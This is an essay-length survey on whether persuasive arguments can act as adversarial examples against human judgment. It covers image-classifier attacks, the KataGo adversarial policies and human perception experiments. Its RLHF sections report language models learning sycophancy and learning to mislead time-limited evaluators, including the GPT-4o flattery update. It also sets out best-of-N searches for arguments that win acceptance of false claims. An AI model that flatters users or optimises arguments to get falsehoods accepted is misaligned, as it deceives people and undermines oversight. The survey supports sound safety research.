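# Persuasive arguments as adversarial examples against human judgment

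## What it means to call an argument an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has found by searching for whatever makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In the standard illustration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier (a program that labels what a picture shows), correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then altered the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reprints the result.

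Some AI safety researchers suspect that an argument can be an adversarial example too. Someone who wants people to believe a falsehood could write thousands of arguments for it and keep the one that convinces the most readers. Training that rewards an AI system for pleasing people might do much the same without anyone intending it. If human reasoning has weaknesses that ordinary life rarely exposes, such a search could find them.

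### How the image attack works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They took an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$ of their own choosing, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier return that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, $\|r\|_2$ measures the overall size of the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the allowed range. In one set of pictures altered to fool a network named AlexNet, the network classified every picture as "ostrich", whatever it showed. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

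Later work more often fixes the maximum size of the change in advance. An adversarial example is then an image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \neq y$, where $y$ is the true label of both $x$ and $x'$. The true label must stay the same because if the alteration really had turned the panda into a gibbon, the new label would be correct.

To find such images quickly, Goodfellow and colleagues reused the machinery that trains the network in the first place. During training, a cost function $J(\theta,x,y)$ measures how far the network's output for image $x$ is from the true label $y$, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the cost falls. The same calculation works on the pixels, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains. Hold the parameters still, work out for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the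 cost, and move it by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the cost:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how sensitive the loss $J$ is to each pixel. Taking only its sign means that no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough for GoogLeNet. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A targeted variant replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. This variant is closer to persuasion, since a persuader has a particular conclusion in mind.

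### The same parts in an argument

| Part | Image classifier | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The pixels of a picture | The text of an argument for some claim |
| Classifier | A network that returns a label | The judgment of a reader, or of any other judge who decides whether to accept the argument |
| True label | What the picture shows | Whether the claim is true |
| Perturbation | Small changes to pixels | The choice of wording, evidence and structure |
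| Successful attack | The network returns a wrong label | The judge accepts a false claim |

Written as an optimisation, the argument version takes a false claim $c$ and the set $A(c)$ of arguments that somebody could make for it. Let $p_J(c \mid a)$ be the credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that judge $J$ has in the claim after reading argument $a$. The attacker wants

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A(c)} \; p_J(c \mid a)$$

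The objective in the image case is nearly identical. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues set a fixed limit on how much a picture can be altered, then look for the alteration that maximizes the probability a classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class.

That limit has no counterpart in the argument version. In an image attack, it guarantees that the picture still shows a panda. An argument needs no such guarantee, because whoever runs the search fixes the claim first, and rewording the case for a claim doesn't change whether the claim is true. Without $\epsilon$, someone searching for arguments can try a much wider range of changes than someone searching for images. A check becomes necessary again when the attacker rewords the claim itself. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026)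 describes such an attack, in which a language model rewrites claims with persuasion techniques to mislead automated fact-checkers. The researchers required only that true claims stay true and false ones stay false, not that the new wording mean exactly what the old one did. In a validation study, fewer than 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false under the 15 techniques they kept.

Elsayed and colleagues correct two common misunderstandings of the definition. The change does not have to be imperceptible, and a mistake does not mean a departure from human judgment. If the definition included either condition, people could not have adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues use the example of judging whether a number is prime, which has a right answer that hurried people are probably not very good at giving. Likewise, a reader who notices every word of an argument and agrees with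 all of it can still be mistaken.

The definition is hard to apply when human opinion is the only source of truth. In their experiment, Elsayed and colleagues took the true class of a picture to be whatever a person with unlimited time would call it, and they warned that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard. Such a standard exists for questions about a long text or about whether a program works, but not for many questions about politics or ethics. Arguments also raise a problem that images don't, because a judge can accept a false claim without reasoning badly. For example, an advocate who presents six true facts and leaves out a seventh may mislead a reader who weighs the six correctly. The definition still counts this as a successful attack, although the weakness lies partly in what the reader had a chance to check.

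The attacker also needs a different method, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's credence with respect to the words on a page, so the one-step formula can't be used directly. The attacker must instead produce $N$ candidate arguments for the claim, have the judge (or a model that predicts the judge's verdicts) score them, and keep the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-$N$ when they apply it to the outputs of a language model. The number $N$ is a simple measure of search strength, meaning how hard the attacker has looked.

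### Falsehoods met by chance and falsehoods found by search

People often meet persuasive falsehoods that nobody selected from many alternatives for their power to mislead, such as those in a careless newspaper column or a friend's confident explanation. Szegedy and colleagues show how much such selection can matter, at least for classifiers. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about 51% of the digits still got the right label. When they searched for changes that would fool a given network, it labeled none of the altered digits correctly, even though the changes were roughly a sixteenth the size of the noise.

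The same could hold for a reader. Suppose a reader accepts one in every hundred arguments for false claims, which would be an excellent record in daily life. An advocate who can try 200 different arguments for one false claim on this reader has about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, if the verdicts are independent. Some of these successes would be flukes that a second reading would undo. A systematic error, which the reader makes every time on a certain kind of input, would be more useful to an attacker because an argument that exploits it will keep working. So a judge's record on ordinary arguments is little evidence of how the same judge would fare against selected ones. Similarly, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that an AI system that evaluates actions may be unsafe as the target of an enormous search even if it is nearly always right on natural inputs.

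### Intent to deceive and training for approval

In Goodfellow's definition, which Elsayed and colleagues quote, an attacker designs the input intentionally. Propagandists and swindlers fit that description. A training process has no intentions, but it can search for the same kind of input.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, lay out the usual steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Finally they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty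 for moving too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the adjusted model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original, KL measures how much their outputs differ, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes for approval. The formula has no term for truth, so truth matters only to the extent that the people who made the comparisons preferred true answers. This can lead to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model scores agreement above correction, averaged over prompts that contain a false belief, then even light training to raise its scores makes agreement more common.

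RLHF selects answers because people approve of them, not because they are false, and sometimes the most convincing answer is convincing because it is right. The process produces an adversarial example only when whatever won approval also hid the error. Irving and Askell make a related distinction in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), where they say that a system trained on human judgments might mislead people without intending to deceive them, since it may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

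It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF does this in practice than in theory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and what score it earns in training. The researchers trained small language models and gave evaluators a few minutes to check each output. After RLHF, evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions about long passages 24.1 percentage points more often, and faulty programs 18.3 points more often, while the models hardly improved at the tasks. The researchers called this unintended sophistry, to distinguish it from experiments that deliberately make a model misleading.

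Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and doubt that "unintended" is the right word. The training set-up cut the passages so short that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. Under those conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can only improve its reward by sounding correct. When they repaired one of the question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not repeat the tests on people. The original figures are therefore evidence about arguments trained against a judge that cannot check them, but they reveal rather little about RLHF as developers normally run it.

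Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in deployed products where the feedback came from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version's responses catered to users to the point of validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had not intended to make the model flatter users, so the episode is decent evidence that rewarding approval can go wrong by accident, although OpenAI's account gives no count of false claims that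 users came to believe.

### A weak and a strong reading

The claim that people have adversarial examples can mean two quite different things. The weak reading is that some inputs mislead people, which optical illusions and well-known fallacies already establish. The strong reading is that human judgment is reliable only in a small region of possible inputs, roughly the kind people are used to, and goes wrong across much of the space around it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, proposed the strong reading in 2018 and concluded that human judgment deserves much less trust. Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, also AI safety researchers, questioned how far the parallel with adversarial examples holds.

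The image results do not fit neatly under either heading, because errors can be rare and still lie close to any starting point. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would seldom hit, which suggests that the classifier is mostly right in that space. Yet they found such a pocket very close to every image they tried. If arguments are at all similar, the proportion of possible arguments that mislead people matters less than whether a search of practical size can find a misleading one for an attacker's chosen false claim.

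The two readings imply different results for such a search. If people merely have some blind spots, the search should succeed on certain topics and with certain readers, then stall. If the strong reading is right, the false acceptance rate (the share of arguments for false claims that the judge accepts) should keep rising as the search gets stronger, even among careful readers with time to think.

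Irving and Askell did not know whether people judge well enough for AI training to rely on them, and they called on social scientists to find out through experiments, using questions with known answers and plausible wrong ones. Because language models could not yet argue well in 2019, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the advocates too, including in debates between an honest advocate and a lying one. They insisted that experimenters study the winning strategy. Experimenters who picked advocates at random might conclude that honesty wins, when more practised advocates would have learned to lie successfully. They conceded that even with trained advocates, experimenters could not rule out a better strategy.

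## Why classifiers can be fooled, and whether the causes apply to people

No experiment can try every argument, so it helps to know why classifiers have adversarial examples. If the cause also applies to people, they probably have the weakness too, even if nobody has found it yet. Researchers have proposed four main causes, and each leads to a different prediction about readers.

### Small changes that add up

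Goodfellow and colleagues blamed simple addition. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results, so that its output is $w^\top x$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by

$$w^\top \left(\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)\right) = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Take a colour picture with 150,528 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01, and the $\epsilon$ of 0.007 that fooled GoogLeNet. Each pixel adds only 0.00007, but together they add about 10.5. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the output would typically move by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a classifier of this kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%.

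Linearity explains adversarial examples less well in deep networks. Many of these networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, although they should lie in the same one if linearity fully explained adversarial examples. It also reports that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random direction.

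A reader who judges an argument by adding up impressions would have the same weakness. Suppose an argument involves 200 independent choices of wording, example and order, each of which can shift the reader's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true) by 0.02. If every choice shifts the reader in the same direction, a reader who starts at 50% ends at about 98%. If the directions are random, the reader typically moves by about seven percentage points. An optimised argument could therefore persuade even if no single sentence had much effect. But 200 is far fewer than the classifier's 150,528 inputs, so each choice needs a larger effect, which makes it easier to notice, and the attacker has to learn which direction each choice shifts the reader. Readers also may not simply add up impressions, since most people would not count a point ten times because an advocate made it ten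 times.

### Rare errors that are never far away

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a classifier that is almost always right could still have errors close to nearly every input. They trained a network to tell whether a point came from an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for mistakes, moving only along the surface of the sphere so that every point they tried was a legitimate example of its class. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

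They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If it classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, then the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

$$d(E) \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. The classifier's errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all lie in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions it starts only about 10% of the way up, because almost all of the surface lies near the equator. Greater accuracy helps little, since cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one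 in ten million only slightly more than doubles the distance.

If arguments were like points on such a sphere, a very careful reader would be only moderately harder to fool than a fairly careful one. Arguments probably aren't much like that, and neither are pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at 1.3. So geometry did not require the network's errors to be that close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise judges that high-dimensional geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

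### Cues that predict well and are easy to fake

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that a fooled classifier is often using real information. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the true label, and let a feature $f$ be any number computed from the input. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

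$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it classify images, whether or not the pattern is robust. Some of these patterns are so faint that people don't see them, and an attacker can reverse them without visibly changing the image.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, and then recorded that wrong label as the correct one. To a person, the new pictures look mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with their proper labels. On a standard set of small pictures with ten classes, guessing would get 10% right, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The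 network trained on wrong labels picked at random got 63.3%. When each class was always given the same wrong label, so that anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, the network still got 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with the labels in normal pictures.

Of the four explanations, this one applies best to arguments. People who write fluently and confidently usually know their subject, so a reader who relies on those qualities does well in ordinary life. If four in five of the well-written arguments a reader meets support true claims, accepting every well-written argument is right 80% of the time. But the same rule leads the reader to accept every argument that an advocate has polished to support a false claim. A second reading won't help, because the polish is still there. Ignoring polish would make the reader somewhat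 less accurate on ordinary arguments.

Ilyas and colleagues also offer a reason to expect that one argument could fool many people. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns. Of five other network designs trained on the relabelled pictures, those that learned the most were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Readers who have learned from the same newspapers and schools may likewise rely on the same cues. One large difference is that people can notice that an argument is well written and decide to discount it, but they can't see the patterns that mislead an image classifier.

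*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separated adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one particular trained network. When the researchers randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Examples built not to fool retrained copies of the network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. These bugs resemble a reader's passing lapse, which a fresh look would correct. Very small alterations relied heavily on bugs, while larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Since nothing limits how far an advocate can rewrite an argument, persuasive arguments seem more likely to exploit cues that people share than one reader's lapses.

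### Inputs that training never covered

A classifier learns from a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and an attacker can search the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work only on the kinds of input they usually receive. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random static until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to estimate the number of independent directions in which such images vary. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for one standard network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class.

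A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, including photographs of dogs. If this makes networks fragile, networks with smaller sets should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks were still far from the figure for photographs.

Applied to people, this explanation amounts to the strong reading, in which judgment fails across much of the unfamiliar space. The measurements don't establish that, because the figure for human concepts comes from collections of photographs, while the figure for networks comes from a deliberate search. Nobody ran the same search on a person, and people recognise cats in many things that aren't photographs. Still, people see the static as static, so at least part of the gap between the two figures is real. In the spheres experiment, the errors lay among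 legitimate examples, so the problem can also occur without unfamiliar inputs.

### Which explanation has the most support

Crawford and colleagues describe the explanation based on predictive features as widely accepted, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that no explanation is. They propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small activations into a large false signal. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found indirect evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition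 in a real image classifier.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used this leakage to predict the direction of successful attacks on small networks, but they regard superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability among several. The superposition account may also be compatible with the features account. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint, easily disturbed ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones.

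The relabelled pictures remain the most direct evidence for any single cause, though Ilyas and colleagues allowed for others. None of this work shows whether human concepts interfere with one another as a network's do. For arguments, the features account has the practical advantage of suggesting that we look for cues that usually accompany true claims but that an author can also add to false ones.

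### Whether skill protects a judge

The board game Go is a good way to test whether only mediocre judges have such weaknesses, because the best programs play far better than any person and have trained against an opponent trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an opposing program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opposing program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not inspect its weights. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

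The resulting attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only a move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

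KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of that defence and two other defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The other replaced its usual type of network with a vision transformer, to see whether the network's design caused the weakness. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searches ahead before each move.

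| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
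| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each hardened version of KataGo did well against the attacks it had trained on but lost to a new one, usually a variation on the same ring. One new attack on the nine-round version took less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. The defences did increase the computing power attacks needed. Looking further ahead also helped, but at 10 million visits KataGo needed over an hour per move and still lost most games.

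So a system can be very skilled on average and still make a blunder that a beginner would avoid. This doesn't show that expert readers have a similar weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from learning only by playing against copies of itself. People argue with many kinds of opponents. The attacker also needed a huge number of practice games against an unchanging KataGo, and a human judge wouldn't stay the same through that many attempts.

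Developers make the same language model in many sizes, which offers another way to look at ability. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters by adding strings of text to their inputs. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, some much larger models did worse than smaller ones. Adversarial training helped at every size, but if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained, though by less as models grew. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data and found that the computing power needed for defensive training to push attack success below 10% grows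 as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs only about four times as much.

The benefit of extra thinking time seems to depend on the same groundwork. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, among models that take both pictures and text, using more computation when answering improved robustness more in those that were already robust. Differences in model size did not explain this. If readers are similar, more time with a misleading argument would mainly help those who already have some idea of what might be wrong with it.

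## Images and sounds that mislead human perception

The most direct tests of whether adversarial examples mislead people have used images and sounds. Pictures suit these tests well because experimenters can measure how much they have changed a picture and usually agree on what it originally showed. The effects range from a two-point shift in which of two pictures people prefer to most viewers naming a different animal.

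### Pictures seen for about 70 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a human visual system, so they optimised each picture against ten image-classifying networks at once, hoping that whatever fooled all ten would also fool people. They placed an artificial retina in front of each network, a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail that people don't see. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could notice such changes, but given time to look, they generally still saw the original animal or vegetable.

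The 38 participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed control pictures with the alteration added upside down. This kept the alteration's strength and texture but meant it no longer matched the picture. People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same numbers of participants and apparently the same data. They put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

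In another condition, neither label was right. A participant might glimpse an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and then have to call it a cat or a dog. People picked the targeted label more often than chance, so the alteration must have carried some information about dogs. The bias was significant only in quick answers.

Elsayed and colleagues saw two possible reasons why people with unlimited time were not fooled, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The brain may use feedback between stages of processing, which these networks lacked, to correct its first impression. Or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that can't be found using such networks.

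### What remains with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked and made much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps per pixel. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Across three experiments of this kind, each with 389 to 396 people, participants gave the answer the alteration was meant to produce roughly 53–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the omelette-style experiment, they did so 52% of the time with the smallest change. A network not used to make the pictures gave the intended answer 85.3% of the time.

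"Which omelette is more cat-like?" is a strange question, and people may interpret it differently. But participants' preferences between the same two pictures depended on which class the question named, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper one. The shift seems real, but it appeared when the photograph's obvious content could not settle the choice. People made few mistakes when they had to say what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 steps.

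### Small changes that alter the category people report

The effect was far larger when Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched with adversarially trained networks instead. They limited the total change to each picture to 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 typically alters each pixel by about 8% of the brightness range, and random noise of that size leaves recognition intact. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

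About 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Changes made using ordinary networks under the same limit had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. In follow-up tests, the disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, though even 800 milliseconds is a short look. The results favour the second of Elsayed's explanations, that people had looked immune to small changes partly because researchers were searching with networks that were poor guides to human vision.

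These participants may not have made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer other than the original label as an error. However, Guo, Lee and colleagues point out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) that once the permitted change exceeds about 20, anyone can "fool" people by pasting in a small picture of something else. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues shows convincingly that a modest change to a picture can transform what people see in it, but it is weaker evidence of adversarial examples because the true label may have changed too.

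Robust networks are also an imperfect guide to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that two robust networks would confidently label differently. They made 1,008 of these pictures by steering an image generator, which kept them recognisable. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each of the four networks matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85–87% of the time.

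The four networks matched participants' answers half the time on average, which the design guaranteed, because two networks gave each picture different labels and only one could match a given answer. However, none of the four matched noticeably more often than the rest. On the same pictures, 17 other robust networks that the researchers hadn't used to make them agreed with participants only 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So a search through a robust network can find changes that affect what people see, but it can also find errors that only the network makes.

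People also differ in how they judge the same image. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers made pictures that were ambiguous to neural networks, then used people's answers to tune the networks. Tuning to the group raised the networks' accuracy in predicting people's answers by about 4%, and further tuning to each individual added about 2%. The researchers then used the tuned networks to make pictures intended to steer particular people's answers.

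### Attacks on single neurons

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded face-selective neurons in macaques and fitted a network to predict the responses of 22 of them. They then altered photographs of human faces until the network predicted the response pattern that monkey faces produce. When they tested the images on two monkeys, the neurons responded to 19% of the most heavily altered faces much as they do to monkey faces.

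People were easier to mislead. They saw each picture for at least a second and had up to four seconds to answer, and four or five people judged each one. With the largest changes, they identified the altered human faces as monkeys 64% of the time. Blurring, noise and other untargeted damage had that effect at most 14% of the time. The researchers also optimised pictures against 14 ordinary networks, much as Elsayed's group had done. Shown without that group's severe time limit, these pictures had almost no effect.

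Yuan and colleagues estimated that fooling people half the time took a mean squared change of about 750, against 2.1 for the networks. Taking square roots, that is a typical change of 27 brightness steps per pixel against 1.4. Even this probably overstates the gap, because an attacker can search a network much more thoroughly than a brain. Simple blending worked better than the neuron model for making monkey faces look human and for making people see faces in noise.

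Guo and colleagues used altered pictures to attack 21 recording sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, showing each picture for 100 milliseconds. After each day's recordings, they retrained their model and designed new pictures. The effect of the smallest alterations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, so the neurons had been more sensitive than the early attacks suggested. Those alterations had a size of 1, on the same scale as the limit of 30 used by Gaziv's group, and 50 people who tried to detect them did no better than chance. Alterations with a size of about 2.5 made a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as to its most preferred.

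The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust ones. Yet alterations this small rarely change what a person sees. Guo and colleagues suggest that either perception is less robust than it seems or some later process corrects the errors of individual neurons. If a later process does correct them, a weakness in one part of a judge may not change the judge's verdict.

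Later work extended this control to groups of neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tested three monkeys, usually recording about ten sites at a time. They made nearly imperceptible changes to pictures that pushed the group's activity in directions chosen in advance, although less strongly than their model predicted. The evidence for human brains is still indirect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes similar searches on models of people's brain scans, but the effect of such pictures on the scans themselves remained unknown.

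### Speech that people mishear

People can also mishear speech because of what they see, since they use their eyes to understand it. In the McGurk effect, someone who hears "baa" while watching a mouth form "vaa" may hear "vaa" or even "gaa", even if they know about the effect. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, studied how much ordinary speech is susceptible to this. They had ten people label pairs of sounds and lip movements to learn which pairs cause confusion. They then drew 200 common words from novels, found 147 that contained suitable sounds, and paired the original audio of each with video of a speaker mouthing an altered version.

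Twenty listeners, who could play each clip up to three times, misheard 24.8% of these words with the video and 10.0% without it. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 points. People also misheard full sentences, despite the added context. The researchers picked about 30 promising sentences from *Little Women* and tested them online on 1,306 people, who could watch each clip only once. After the researchers excluded 112 people who ignored the instructions, the error rate was 13.4% with the original video and 32.8% with the altered one. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

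Errors rose by more than ten percentage points for 23 sentences. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere they say they sampled 300, which would make it about 8%. Either figure is a lower bound on the share of sentences susceptible to the McGurk effect, since they tried only one method and did little searching. Their model also predicted fairly well which words would increase errors. Where it forecast an increase of more than 30 points, the average increase was 50.

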